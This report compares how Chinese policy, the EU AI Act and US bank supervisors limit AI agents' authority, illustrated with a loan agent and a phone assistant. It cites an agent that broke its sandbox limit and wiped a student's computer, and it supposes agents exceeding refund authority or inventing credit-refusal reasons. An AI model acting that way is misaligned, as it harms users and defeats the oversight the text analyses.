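# How China, the European Union and the United States limit the authority of AI agents

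## What an agent's authority is and who sets its limits

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as making a payment or changing a file, rather than only producing text. Its decision authority is the decisions it may make and the conditions under which it may make them. The company that runs an agent sets most of that authority, but governments have started to limit it. Three Chinese government bodies published a policy document on agents in May 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of certain AI systems, whether or not they are agents. In November 2026, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a guide to banks' use of AI.

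These limits affect everyday product decisions. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), a translation of the Chinese document with commentary, lists several: whether an agent may place orders, pay, delete files, write to customers, submit government forms or approve loans. Design teams could once make these decisions alone, but the commentary predicts that more and more of them will become questions for regulators.

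### How an agent acts

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. A model cannot move money on its own, so engineers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are functions in other computer systems, such as a search in a customer database or an instruction to a payment system. They also write a control program that reads the model's output and runs the tools it specifies.

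The work then runs in a loop. The control program gives the model the task and a list of available tools. The model chooses a step and writes a request to call a tool, with the details the tool needs. The control program runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer, when the case passes to a person, or when the control program reaches a limit on time or steps.

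An imaginary bank makes consumer loans in China, the EU and the US and uses an agent to deal with borrowers. The agent answers questions, collects documents such as payslips, changes repayment dates, refunds fees, and approves or refuses loans. A borrower writes that her salary now arrives on the fifth of the month and asks to pay on the eighth instead of the first. The agent's model requests her loan record, which shows no missed payments. It then requests the change of date, receives confirmation from the loan system and writes her a reply. The borrower sees only her message and the reply, but between them the agent has read her file and changed the terms of her loan.

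Before a tool the model has requested runs, the control program can let the request through, reject it or hold it for a person to review. This is usually the easiest time to enforce a limit, because nothing has happened yet and the bank can still prevent harm instead of having to repair it.

The official Chinese definition is similar but more abstract. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) gives it in English, defining agents as systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". An ordinary chatbot has some of these capacities, but execution is the one that makes authority a pressing matter.

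### Ability, permission and authority

People who discuss what an agent "can" do often run three different things together.

An agent's ability is what it can do when nothing restricts it, and it depends on the model and the tools. The loan agent can read a payslip and work out whether the income covers the instalments, but for some payslips it will get the answer wrong.

Its technical permissions are what the surrounding computer systems let it do. They consist of accounts, passwords and access rights, and the bank's IT staff set them.

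An AI agent's authority is the set of decisions that the people responsible for it allow it to make. They express this authority in a policy, a contract or a customer's consent, and a computer system may or may not enforce it.

Any of the three can exceed the others, as the fee refund shows. Suppose the bank's policy allows the agent to refund late fees of up to $40, once a year per customer. But the payment system has only two kinds of account, those that can post refunds and those that cannot. The agent has the first kind, so its permission covers refunds of any size, even though its authority stops at $40. If a customer's insistent message about a $400 charge leads the model to request a refund, the payment system will pay it. The agent will have exceeded its authority by using a permission it properly held, without any break-in or software failure.

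The opposite mismatch does less damage. If the bank authorises the agent to move repayment dates but the IT staff never give it access to the loan system, customers wait and someone complains. A third case is harder to notice. Suppose the agent has both the permission and the authority to approve loans, but misreads the payslips of people with two employers. The bank has given it more authority than it can competently use, and an audit of access rights would not reveal the problem.

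The bank should generally turn a limit into a technical permission where it can. For example, the control program can reject any refund above $40, whatever the model requests. But access rights can't express a condition that calls for judgement, such as "Refund the fee if the customer was in hardship". For such conditions, the bank has to rely on the model's judgement, a person's, or some division of work between them.

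Regulators in China and the US also separate permission from authority, though not always in these words. An official of the Cyberspace Administration of China attributed privacy leaks, unauthorised operations and loss of control to agents' high autonomy and high permission levels, according to Geopolitechs' translation of the official's answers to the press. The policy document itself lists permission management among the security technologies that need research. It covers decision authority in a separate point, under which an agent must not exceed what its user has authorised.

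The American guide distinguishes an agent's authority from its ability. OCC (2026) notes that a simple rules-based agent with the authority to start transactions could present a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The guide also gives banks' examiners a way to separate these elements in writing. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what an agent is for, which data and systems it may access, what actions it could take, and when a person should review its work or suspend it. Broad permissions are also a cybersecurity concern in the guide, because an intruder who takes over an agent gains every permission it holds, including those it never needed.

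Authority also has to come from someone who holds it. The older English meaning of "agent", a person who acts for another, suggests this. Chinese has two families of terms. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) explains that *dàilǐ* means a representative or proxy, whereas *zhìnéngtǐ* means an intelligent entity and stresses the system's independence. The policy document uses *zhìnéngtǐ*, according to the bilingual text from Sinocism, a newsletter on China. That word doesn't indicate whom the agent acts for, and in the case of the loan agent the answer is not obvious. It responds to the borrower's requests, but it belongs to the bank. A borrower can authorise it to fetch her payslips from her employer, but not to lend her the bank's money.

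### The vocabulary of human oversight

Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, correct and stop an AI system while it is in use. Four terms recur in discussions of it. The examples only illustrate what the terms mean, not which arrangement suits which action.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person must approve an action before it happens | The agent prepares a refusal, and a loan officer approves it before the letter goes out |
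| Human on the loop | The agent acts without prior approval while a person monitors it and can intervene | The agent moves repayment dates all day, and an employee watches the changes and can halt them |
| Escalation | The agent passes a decision to a person, or a person passes it to someone more senior | A borrower disputes a fee, the agent hands the case to a complaints clerk, and the clerk takes it to a manager |
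| Override | A person decides to disregard, change or reverse what the agent decided | A loan officer grants a loan that the agent refused |

The first two terms differ in timing. Under the OCC guide's definition, as Morrison Foerster summarizes it, a human on the loop also has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. An employee who watches refunds on a dashboard does not meet that description if they have no means of stopping one, or if they have a stop button but must review four hundred refunds a minute.

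"Human in the loop" can be ambiguous in a sales brochure, because in machine learning the phrase has long had a wider meaning that includes people who label training data or correct a model's mistakes. In the blog post *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, Saxton (2026), a writer with a background in operational technology and defence, complains that the phrase is now used mostly to reassure, and says it is more useful to ask which loop is meant and where the person sits in it. For the bank, the test is whether somebody can stop this particular refund before the money leaves.

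The agent, or a rule in its control program, starts an escalation by handing a decision to a person, whereas a person starts an override by taking the decision back. To do that, the person must notice that something is wrong, and people often don't. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make an approval step ineffective even if it seems adequate as written. For example, a loan officer who confirms every refusal within three seconds is formally part of the decision but contributes very little to it.

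### Three jurisdictions, three kinds of instrument

The Chinese document is the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents* (Implementation Opinions). The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued it jointly with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner. It is a policy document that sets out how the three bodies want agents to develop and what other authorities and companies should work on. It covers the development and use of agents across the whole economy, from factories to courts, and much of it concerns industrial promotion. It is the only one of the three instruments devoted specifically to agents. When DigiChina surveyed the field in October 2025, Chinese rules applied to agents only through older law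 on matters such as recommendation algorithms and generative AI, and direct references to agents appeared mainly in technical standards. The Implementation Opinions add a distinction between decisions reserved to the user, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make itself.

The EU AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It regulates AI systems according to their use and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights because of their purpose or the product they are part of. It divides those duties between the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. A bank is a deployer if it uses a loan agent bought from a software company, and may well be both provider and deployer if it builds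 its own.

The central oversight provision of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14* (2026), requires that whoever oversees a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and bring it to a safe halt. An agent's authority under the Act is therefore limited, in part, by the requirement that a person be able to undo what it does. The provision does not use the word "agent" or list the decisions a machine may take.

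The OCC's November guide (the OCC framework) is supervisory guidance, meaning a regulator's statement of sound practice that informs inspections but is not an enforceable rule. It covers banks' use of AI in ordinary business, including credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. It is intended for the examiners who inspect banks, and the OCC says it sets no new expectations for the banks themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Bankers will still read it closely. By the summer of 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, were raising AI in every routine examination and asking about uses that included lending, according to a Reuters report relayed by Tolomia (2026).

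All three sets of rules cover the loan agent. The Implementation Opinions list credit approval as a financial use of agents, the AI Act classifies assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, and the OCC puts credit decisions first in its list of bank activities.

### "Super Intelligence" in American documents

The OCC framework uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, to mean AI, and "SI agents" to mean AI agents. Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

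The order defines SI by pointing to the existing statutory definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). This differs from the ordinary meaning of superintelligence, normally one word, which is a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. A footnote in the OCC framework repeats the reference to the statute and mentions the technology's promise and potential, but this does not narrow the definition. The "simple rules-based agent" in the OCC's example therefore counts as SI, although it is not superintelligent in the ordinary sense.

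The legal definition could still change. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new one for Congress, including advice on whether it should replace the definition now in the statute. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that, until Congress acts, federal law covers the same technologies as before, and existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term. Wiley also warns that federal vocabulary may diverge from that of state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance programmes.

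Some of that drift is already visible. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", and Giella found both terms on the websites of federal departments. For the bank, this is mostly a filing problem. Its register of systems will list the same loan agent as AI for European purposes and as SI for the OCC, so a search for one term will miss records that use only the other.

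## Finding which rules apply and how binding they are

For each place where it lends, the bank has to find out whether the rules cover its loan agent, when they start to apply, and what can happen if the bank breaks them. China's policy document on agents is not enforceable by itself, but older Chinese laws already bind the bank. The EU's AI Act carries heavy fines, but its main duties for a loan agent do not apply until December 2027. US bank supervisors say they will not enforce their AI guidance as law, but they can still act against a bank if its agent puts the bank in danger.

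### China's policy document on agents

The Implementation Opinions cover the loan agent, but it is less clear whether they oblige the bank to do anything. In Geopolitechs' translation, they have 38 numbered points, most of which assign tasks to government departments, standards bodies or industry, such as researching a technology, drafting a standard or encouraging open-source projects. Even the point on decision authority, which sorts decisions by how far the user must be involved, calls for clear boundaries but does not define them.

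The text has no start date and no penalties. As a policy document, it could not have created penalties, because China's Administrative Penalty Law allows only laws, regulations and formal government rules to do so. The state news agency Xinhua called the document "implementation guidelines" on the day it came out, which is a fair description.

The document comes closest to enforcement in "sensitive sectors and key industries". There, the internet regulator and the sector's regulator are to decide where companies may use agents, and to apply filing requirements, testing and product recalls. They are to do this under existing laws, regulations and standards, so the power to order a recall has to come from another text. For entertainment and office work, the document relies on self-assessment, reporting and platform rules. It does not list the sensitive sectors, but Geopolitechs expects agents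 that control financial risk to face the stricter treatment.

The three issuing bodies have promised supporting policies, and more detailed texts on agents have begun to appear. Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* records that the national cybersecurity standards committee held a public consultation on a draft guide from 29 July to 12 August 2026. Such practice guides are recommendations.

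Industry has also made its own commitments, as the Implementation Opinions encourage. In November, 20 organisations led by a research institute under the industry ministry launched a "self-discipline convention" on agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi are among the founders, and its eight measures include security defences and user protection. A bank that buys its agent from one of these companies can ask how the supplier keeps its promises, but the convention does not give regulators any new power to fine the bank.

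### What took effect on 15 July 2026

The Implementation Opinions date from 8 May, and nothing in them changed status on 15 July 2026, but many reports give them the start date of a different text. Nair, in *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework*, describes the Implementation Opinions and interim measures on anthropomorphic AI services as two "binding regulations" that China activated on 15 July. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, is less specific but also lists a development on AI agents among three that China introduced in July.

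The interim measures did take effect that day. Five government bodies issued them on 10 April as a numbered order, and the last article sets the effective date, as the full Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) shows. The July issue of *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, lists the interim measures among that month's legal developments but has no entry for the Implementation Opinions.

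The interim measures deal with AI companions. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction to the public in China. They exclude customer service, question answering and work assistants, unless these involve continuing emotional interaction. The loan agent therefore falls outside the measures while it answers questions about loans. If the bank gave it a warm personality and had it check every evening on a customer anxious about debt, the exclusion would be much less certain to apply.

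A provider that breaks the interim measures faces the penalties in existing laws. If those laws provide none, the authorities can issue a warning or public criticism and order the provider to make corrections and suspend new registrations. If the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $15,000, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). The maximum fine doubles if the violation harms people's life or health.

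The mix-up is understandable, because the three bodies behind the Implementation Opinions also signed the interim measures and published the two texts within a month of each other. The word "agent" probably added to the confusion, because Chinese chatbot apps also use it for customised characters that people talk to. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, reported that two of these apps would close their agent features on 15 July, and that some users objected, citing their long-term companionship with the agents. ByteDance's Doubao attributed the closure to "product adjustment". Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, connected the closures with the interim measures, under a headline about companies "disabling AI agents". A reader who saw only the headline could easily have concluded that a law on agents had taken effect.

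If the bank's compliance team makes this error, it may spend months preparing for penalties that do not exist and give too little attention to the laws under which a regulator could punish the bank.

### The Chinese laws that do bind the bank

An authority that wanted to penalise the bank over its agent would use more general law. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey by lawyers at the firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), describes China's AI rules as a series of ministry regulations under three basic laws: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

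The Personal Information Protection Law matters most for lending. It requires automated decisions about people to be transparent and fair. If such a decision significantly affects someone's interests, that person can demand an explanation and can reject a decision made by automated means alone. A borrower the agent turns down has a strong case for using both rights. For serious violations, the law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. The 50 million yuan limit is 500 times the usual maximum under the interim measures on AI companions. The law also applies to companies abroad that handle the data of people in China to offer them products or services.

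Two of the ministry regulations may also apply. The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, also cover algorithms that schedule tasks and make decisions. The Han Kun survey explains that these rules forbid companies from using consumers' preferences or trading habits to set unreasonably different prices or other terms. This ban could apply if the agent learned to offer fee refunds only to customers likely to leave.

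The rules on generative AI have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in China, and Latham & Watkins note that they expressly cover foreign providers. The rules likely cover the loan agent because it writes to borrowers, but probably not a tool that only drafts notes for the bank's staff.

Chinese regulators already use their general powers against AI products. In the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI applications, the internet regulator dealt with more than 14,000 rule-breaking products, according to Merits & Tree's digest. The digest also reports that the state economic planner has called for faster work on a general AI law, so the legal basis may change.

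A borrower can also go to court without waiting for a regulator. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, covering fault, platform liability and the burden of proof. The articles draw on existing law such as the Civil Code, according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026). Chinese courts had sometimes ruled differently on who is liable when AI causes harm, according to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. The guidance should make the cost of an agent's mistake somewhat easier to predict.

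### How an agent becomes high-risk in the EU

The oversight duty in Article 14 of the AI Act applies to an agent only if it is a high-risk system, and Article 6 sets out two ways it can qualify as one.

A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and needs an independent assessment before sale. An agent that adjusts the dose in a hospital's infusion pump could qualify. A system can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, policing and access to essential services. The loan agent fits the entry for evaluating individuals' creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, which excludes systems used to detect financial fraud. An agent that lent only to companies would not fit, because the entry covers only individuals.

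Article 6 exempts some systems that have a listed purpose but pose no significant risk of harm. A system may qualify if, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for an assessment. The bank might claim this exemption for an agent that collects payslips and hands them to a loan officer. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which in EU law means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as their economic situation. An agent that judges whether a borrower can afford a loan profiles that borrower, so it does not qualify. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before putting the system on the market.

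Under the draft guidelines on high-risk classification that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026, human involvement, such as a loan officer's, does not remove a system's high-risk status. This reading fits the AI Act, which classifies systems by what they are for (Article 6) and requires people to oversee high-risk ones (Article 14). If a person's presence took a system out of the high-risk class, a provider could escape the oversight duty by complying with it.

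The guidelines show how the Commission reads the Act, but they do not bind the courts, and a draft carries less weight than a final version. The bank should check whether a final version exists before it relies on a detail of the draft.

The bank has more choice in how it divides the work between systems. Annex III does not mention changing repayment dates or refunding late fees, but if one system does these things and also assesses creditworthiness, the whole system is high-risk. A separate system for dates and fees could fall outside the high-risk category, provided the separation is real. In the earlier example, the agent checked a borrower's record for missed payments before moving her payment date. If it uses such checks to decide who deserves more time, a supervisor may ask whether it has begun to evaluate creditworthiness.

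### EU dates, fines and reach

The high-risk duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, moved that date to 2 December 2027, which is the deadline for the loan agent. For systems that are high-risk because of a product under Annex I, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Systems already in use before the deadline are exempt from these duties unless their design later changes significantly. The bank should not rely on this exemption, because companies often replace the model behind an agent, add tools or widen its tasks, and any of these could count as a significant change.

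Other EU duties already apply. The AI Act has banned certain practices since February 2025, including manipulation that causes significant harm. Since August 2026 it has also required providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. A bank that lets its agent refuse loans on its own in 2026 therefore has a legal problem well before the high-risk duties begin.

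Once these rules begin to apply, a provider or deployer that breaches them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A bank with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. For a banned practice, the maximum is €35 million or 7% of turnover, again whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts in both cases. The national supervisor that already oversees a bank's finances is normally also in charge of enforcing the rules on its lending systems.

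The EU AI Act applies to providers that place a system on the EU market, wherever they are established, and to providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used inside it. A bank in New York whose agent assesses a borrower in Lyon is therefore covered, even if every server is in the United States. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative within the EU before it offers a high-risk system there.

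### US guidance and why it leaves agents out

In the United States, the first thing to check is the bank's charter. The OCC supervises national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. A bank with a state charter answers to its state and to either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The OCC wrote its November framework for its own examiners, not for those of the other regulators.

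The three federal agencies share guidance on model risk, the danger that a model's output leads a bank to lose money or make bad decisions. On 17 April 2026 they replaced their 2011 version with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 26-2. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. Footnote 3 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

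Because of this exclusion, the guidance can cover only part of a loan decision. Suppose the agent requests a credit score from a conventional statistical model and then writes a refusal based on it. SR 26-2's principles on testing, validation and monitoring apply to the scoring model, but not to the language model that interprets the score and acts on it. The bank still needs controls for the language model, because under the same footnote its general risk management should determine how it governs any tool the guidance does not cover. The agencies give no specific advice there on how to do this.

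SR 26-2 does not create duties, even for the models it covers. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", and they expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC announced in its covering bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Such a request would not itself oblige banks to change anything.

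Nair reports that the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, knew of no government guidance specifically on agentic AI as of 6 July. The OCC's framework of 4 November addressed agents directly. Its table of contents lists a chapter on extending model risk management, so OCC examiners now have material on a subject that SR 26-2 had left open.

The OCC has said that the framework sets no new expectations. Newsroom America reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework even to assess their own AI, and that examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC means the framework to supplement existing practices rather than to create a regulatory regime for AI. A bank can therefore depart from it without breaking any rule, though examiners will probably ask why.

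### When a US supervisor can still act

Supervisors' power to act comes from statute, and footnote 1 of SR 26-2 notes that they may still take action over violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. Under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, a supervisor that finds an unsafe or unsound practice can order the bank to stop it, repair the damage and restrict the activity. Courts have generally interpreted the phrase as conduct that departs from accepted standards of prudent banking and creates an abnormal risk of loss.

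An examiner's case must therefore rest on what the bank did and the danger this created, not on the bank's failure to follow the OCC framework. Suppose the agent approved thousands of loans after misreading the payslips of people with two employers, managers knew about the errors, and nobody could stop the agent. The OCC could call this unsafe lending, just as it could if careless employees had made the same loans. The framework might still have helped the examiner find the problem.

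A supervisor must prove more to fine a bank than to issue an order. For an unsafe practice, it must show recklessness and either a pattern of misconduct, a loss that is more than minimal, or a gain for the bank. The largest fines, up to $1 million a day before adjustment for inflation, are for banks that knowingly engage in the practice and cause a substantial loss.

Supervisors have also become more selective. The OCC and the FDIC have issued a joint final rule on unsafe or unsound practices and on "matters requiring attention", the formal notices in which examiners tell a bank to fix a problem. The OCC says the aim is to concentrate on the most significant risks and violations, in a statement carried in Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. The proposed rule tied unsafe practices to material harm to a bank's finances. The Paypers'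 *OCC revises bank enforcement and supervision policies* describes the changes as part of a wider effort to reduce the regulatory burden on banks. An agent's wrongful refund of one $400 charge is very unlikely to count as an unsafe practice, but an error repeated across the loan book might.

An action can break the law however small the loss it causes. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for instance, entitles a person who is refused credit to the specific reasons. If a bank's agent invents a plausible reason or gives a vague one, the bank may have broken the law with a single letter, regardless of what the guidance on AI covers.

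The table sets out the position for the loan agent in each place.

| Instrument | Does it cover the loan agent? | Date | Force | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Implementation Opinions | Yes | Issued 8 May 2026; no start date | Policy document | None of its own |
| China: interim measures on human-like interaction | No, unless it offers continuing emotional interaction | 15 July 2026 | Binding | Warnings, suspension, fines of up to 200,000 yuan |
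| China: Personal Information Protection Law | Yes | In force since November 2021 | Binding | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover in serious cases |
| EU: AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, because it assesses individuals' creditworthiness | 2 December 2027 (2 August 2028 for Annex I products) | Binding | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU: draft guidelines on high-risk systems | Yes, as an aid to reading Article 6 | Published 19 May 2026 | Not binding | None of their own |
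| US: SR 26-2 | No, but it covers a conventional scoring model that the agent uses | 17 April 2026 | Supervisory guidance | None for non-compliance |
| US: OCC framework | Yes, at banks the OCC supervises | 4 November 2026 | Guide for examiners | None of its own |
| US: Federal Deposit Insurance Act | Yes, if its use amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice or breaks a law | Already in force | Binding | Orders to stop and correct; daily fines in graver cases |

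## Sorting an agent's actions under the Chinese opinions

Point 6 of the Implementation Opinions divides an agent's decisions into three kinds. The Opinions carry no penalties, but a company that designs an agent for China still has to decide what to do about this point. In Geopolitechs' translation, it is two sentences long and gives no examples.

### Three kinds of decision and two rights

Only the user may make a user-only decision. The agent may make a user-authorised decision once the user has given permission, and it may make an autonomous decision on its own. Point 6 calls for clarity about the boundaries between the three kinds and the permissions each requires, within the limits of law, social morality and ethics.

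The user keeps the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the right to make the final decision. If a phone assistant picks a delivery slot by itself, the user must be able to find out and change it. Point 6 does not specify when the user must find out. A notice an hour later may be soon enough to change a delivery slot, but it is too late to undo the purchase of a non-refundable ticket. Point 6 therefore seems to imply that an agent should not make a decision alone if the user could not reverse it after finding out, though it does not state this as a rule.

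Point 6 also bars agents from exceeding the user's authorisation. For example, an assistant with access to a whole photo album exceeds its authorisation if the user asks it to delete one picture and it deletes ten.

Chinese texts on agents use *shòuquán* (授权) for the authorisation a user gives. *Quánxiàn* (权限) can mean an access right in a computer system or the limit of someone's authority. Exceeding one's *quánxiàn* is *yuèquán* (越权). In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), the official who warned of unauthorised actions called them *yuèquán cāozuò* and listed phone assistants first among the products now spreading. The user's two rights have a counterpart in Article 44 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which gives people a right to know (*zhīqíngquán*, 知情权) and a right to decide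 (*juédìngquán*, 决定权) how others process their data.

All of this assumes the agent works for its user, which makes point 6 awkward to apply to the bank's loan agent. If the borrower is the user, her right to the final decision cannot mean she approves her own loan. If the bank is the user, point 6 gives the borrower no rights, and her protection has to come from the Personal Information Protection Law.

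### The field of use is a separate matter

Press accounts often merge points 6 and 11 into a "three-tier" scheme, taking the number three from point 6 and the tiers from point 11. Point 11 sets the level of governance by field of use. Sensitive sectors are subject to filing, testing and recalls, while office work and entertainment are subject to self-assessment and platform rules.

Point 6 determines how far the user takes part in a single decision, while point 11 determines how closely the state supervises agents in a given field. Even in a lightly supervised field, only the user may make some decisions, such as whether an office agent should sign a contract. A hospital's agent can look up a ward's telephone number without asking anybody, although its field is strictly supervised.

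A company that treats the two points as one may wrongly conclude that an office product can act autonomously throughout because its field is low-risk. It may also wrongly assume that a patient's consent is enough for a medical agent when the health regulator has not permitted that use, but a user cannot authorise what the regulator has ruled out.

General-purpose assistants are hard to place under point 11 because their field changes with each request. A phone assistant that orders a vacuum cleaner filter is doing an everyday errand, but if it then fills in a loan application, it has moved into finance. Point 11 does not specify whether the stricter treatment would then cover the whole product or only that task.

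### A phone assistant runs an errand

Suppose a user asks her phone assistant to find the cheapest filter for her vacuum cleaner, buy it, and delete the shop's old messages. The assistant compares prices, adds the filter to the basket, pays, and deletes the messages.

Comparing prices is plausibly an autonomous decision, since the assistant only reads shop pages and commits her to nothing. Her right to know still matters, because if the assistant leaves out shops that pay its maker no commission, she may overpay without noticing unless she can see which shops it compared.

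Filling the basket is probably autonomous too, because she can empty it again. One could equally call it user-authorised because her request covers it, and the difference is small in practice.

Payment fits best among the user-authorised decisions, because the user asked the assistant to buy the filter. Point 4 of the Implementation Opinions also lists "compliant payments" among the technologies agents need, which suggests that payment isn't always reserved to the user. A cautious company could still reserve it, since nothing in point 6 prevents this.

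How to classify deletion depends on whether she can recover the messages. If the phone keeps them in a bin for thirty days, she can still make the final decision, and her request is probably enough authorisation. If the phone deletes them immediately and permanently, she can't, and she may lose a receipt she needs for the guarantee. There is a good case for treating permanent deletion as user-only, or at least for having the agent ask her again first.

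A company therefore can't sort an agent's actions by the names of its tools. "Delete" is a different kind of action when there is a bin to recover files from, and where the agent acts can matter as much as what it does. *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (李, 2026) relates a case that Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, described at a computing conference. A student authorised an agent to reproduce a software vulnerability, but only inside a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and wiped all the data.

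### What point 6 leaves open

The errand is harder to sort if the user gave permission long ago. Suppose she ticked a box allowing the assistant to shop for her when she set up the phone, and eight months later it buys a filter because the old one is due for replacement. Point 6 does not specify whether the user must authorise each action or each task, or can authorise everything at once. 第一财经's *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026), a commentary that argues for basing agent law on the user's authorisation, concedes that a one-off general authorisation may not match what a particular task involves, and that its scope may be hard to establish in a dispute.

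Point 6 has no spending limits either. A user who asks for the cheapest filter has not set a maximum price. She may expect to pay 90 yuan, but if only the manufacturer's original part is in stock, the cheapest filter might cost 600.

Engineers can deal with part of this by writing the authorisation in a form that a program can check. 虎嗅网's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026) describes authorisations that record whom the agent acts for, its budget, when the permission expires and how far the agent may pass it on. The user's request might become a permission to buy one filter for at most 150 yuan, valid until Sunday. The control program would then reject the 600-yuan order.

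The same commentary gives a rule for agents that hand work to other agents. The receiving agent may have only permissions that the delegating agent has. This stops authority from growing as it moves down a chain, but it does not limit total spending. If the assistant has 150 yuan and gives two helper agents 100 yuan each, each helper is within the limit, but together they can spend 200. The control program therefore also has to deduct what the assistant has already handed out.

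Sub-tasks that the user never foresaw are the hardest to sort. Suppose the lowest price is only for members of the shop's club, and membership is free for the first month and then 15 yuan a month. Joining costs nothing today, so the order passes the budget check. The user asked for the cheapest filter, but she probably did not mean to subscribe to anything. Wei Tao, the chief technology security officer of Ant Group, explains in 李's report that agents work mainly through natural language, which is ambiguous, so it is difficult to define the boundaries of control precisely.

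A speaker at the same conference proposed letting AI call tools but not widen its own permissions. This engineering rule is useful and fairly easy to test, but it would not prevent the club membership, because the assistant needs no new permission to join.

### What the software association's standard adds

The China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025), which predates the Implementation Opinions, gives the most specific answers. This standard, T/SIA 065-2025, took effect on 10 October 2025. It is a group standard, meaning that an industry body issues it and companies adopt it voluntarily. It covers agents on phones, computers and wearable devices that work with other companies' apps, so it would apply to the phone assistant but not to a loan agent that runs on the bank's own servers.

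Under its strictest rule, an agent should not carry out operations that affect the user's property or personal safety on the user's behalf. An annex gives examples:

- payments and transfers, including payments that need no password
- trades in shares, funds and futures, and loan transactions
- closing an account or changing its password
- accepting agreements and signing electronically
- permanent deletion, such as emptying the recycle bin
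- unlocking a door, a safe or a car

A second annex lists sensitive actions, such as sending a message or placing an order without paying for it. When an agent takes one of these actions by operating another company's app, it should show the user a reminder and let her stop it at any time.

| Action | Plausible kind under point 6 | Treatment under T/SIA 065-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare prices | Autonomous | General consent before the agent starts |
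| Fill the basket | Autonomous or user-authorised | General consent; not on either list |
| Place the order without paying | User-authorised | Reminder and a way to stop |
| Pay | User-authorised | The agent should not do it |
| Move messages to a bin | User-authorised | General consent; not on either list |
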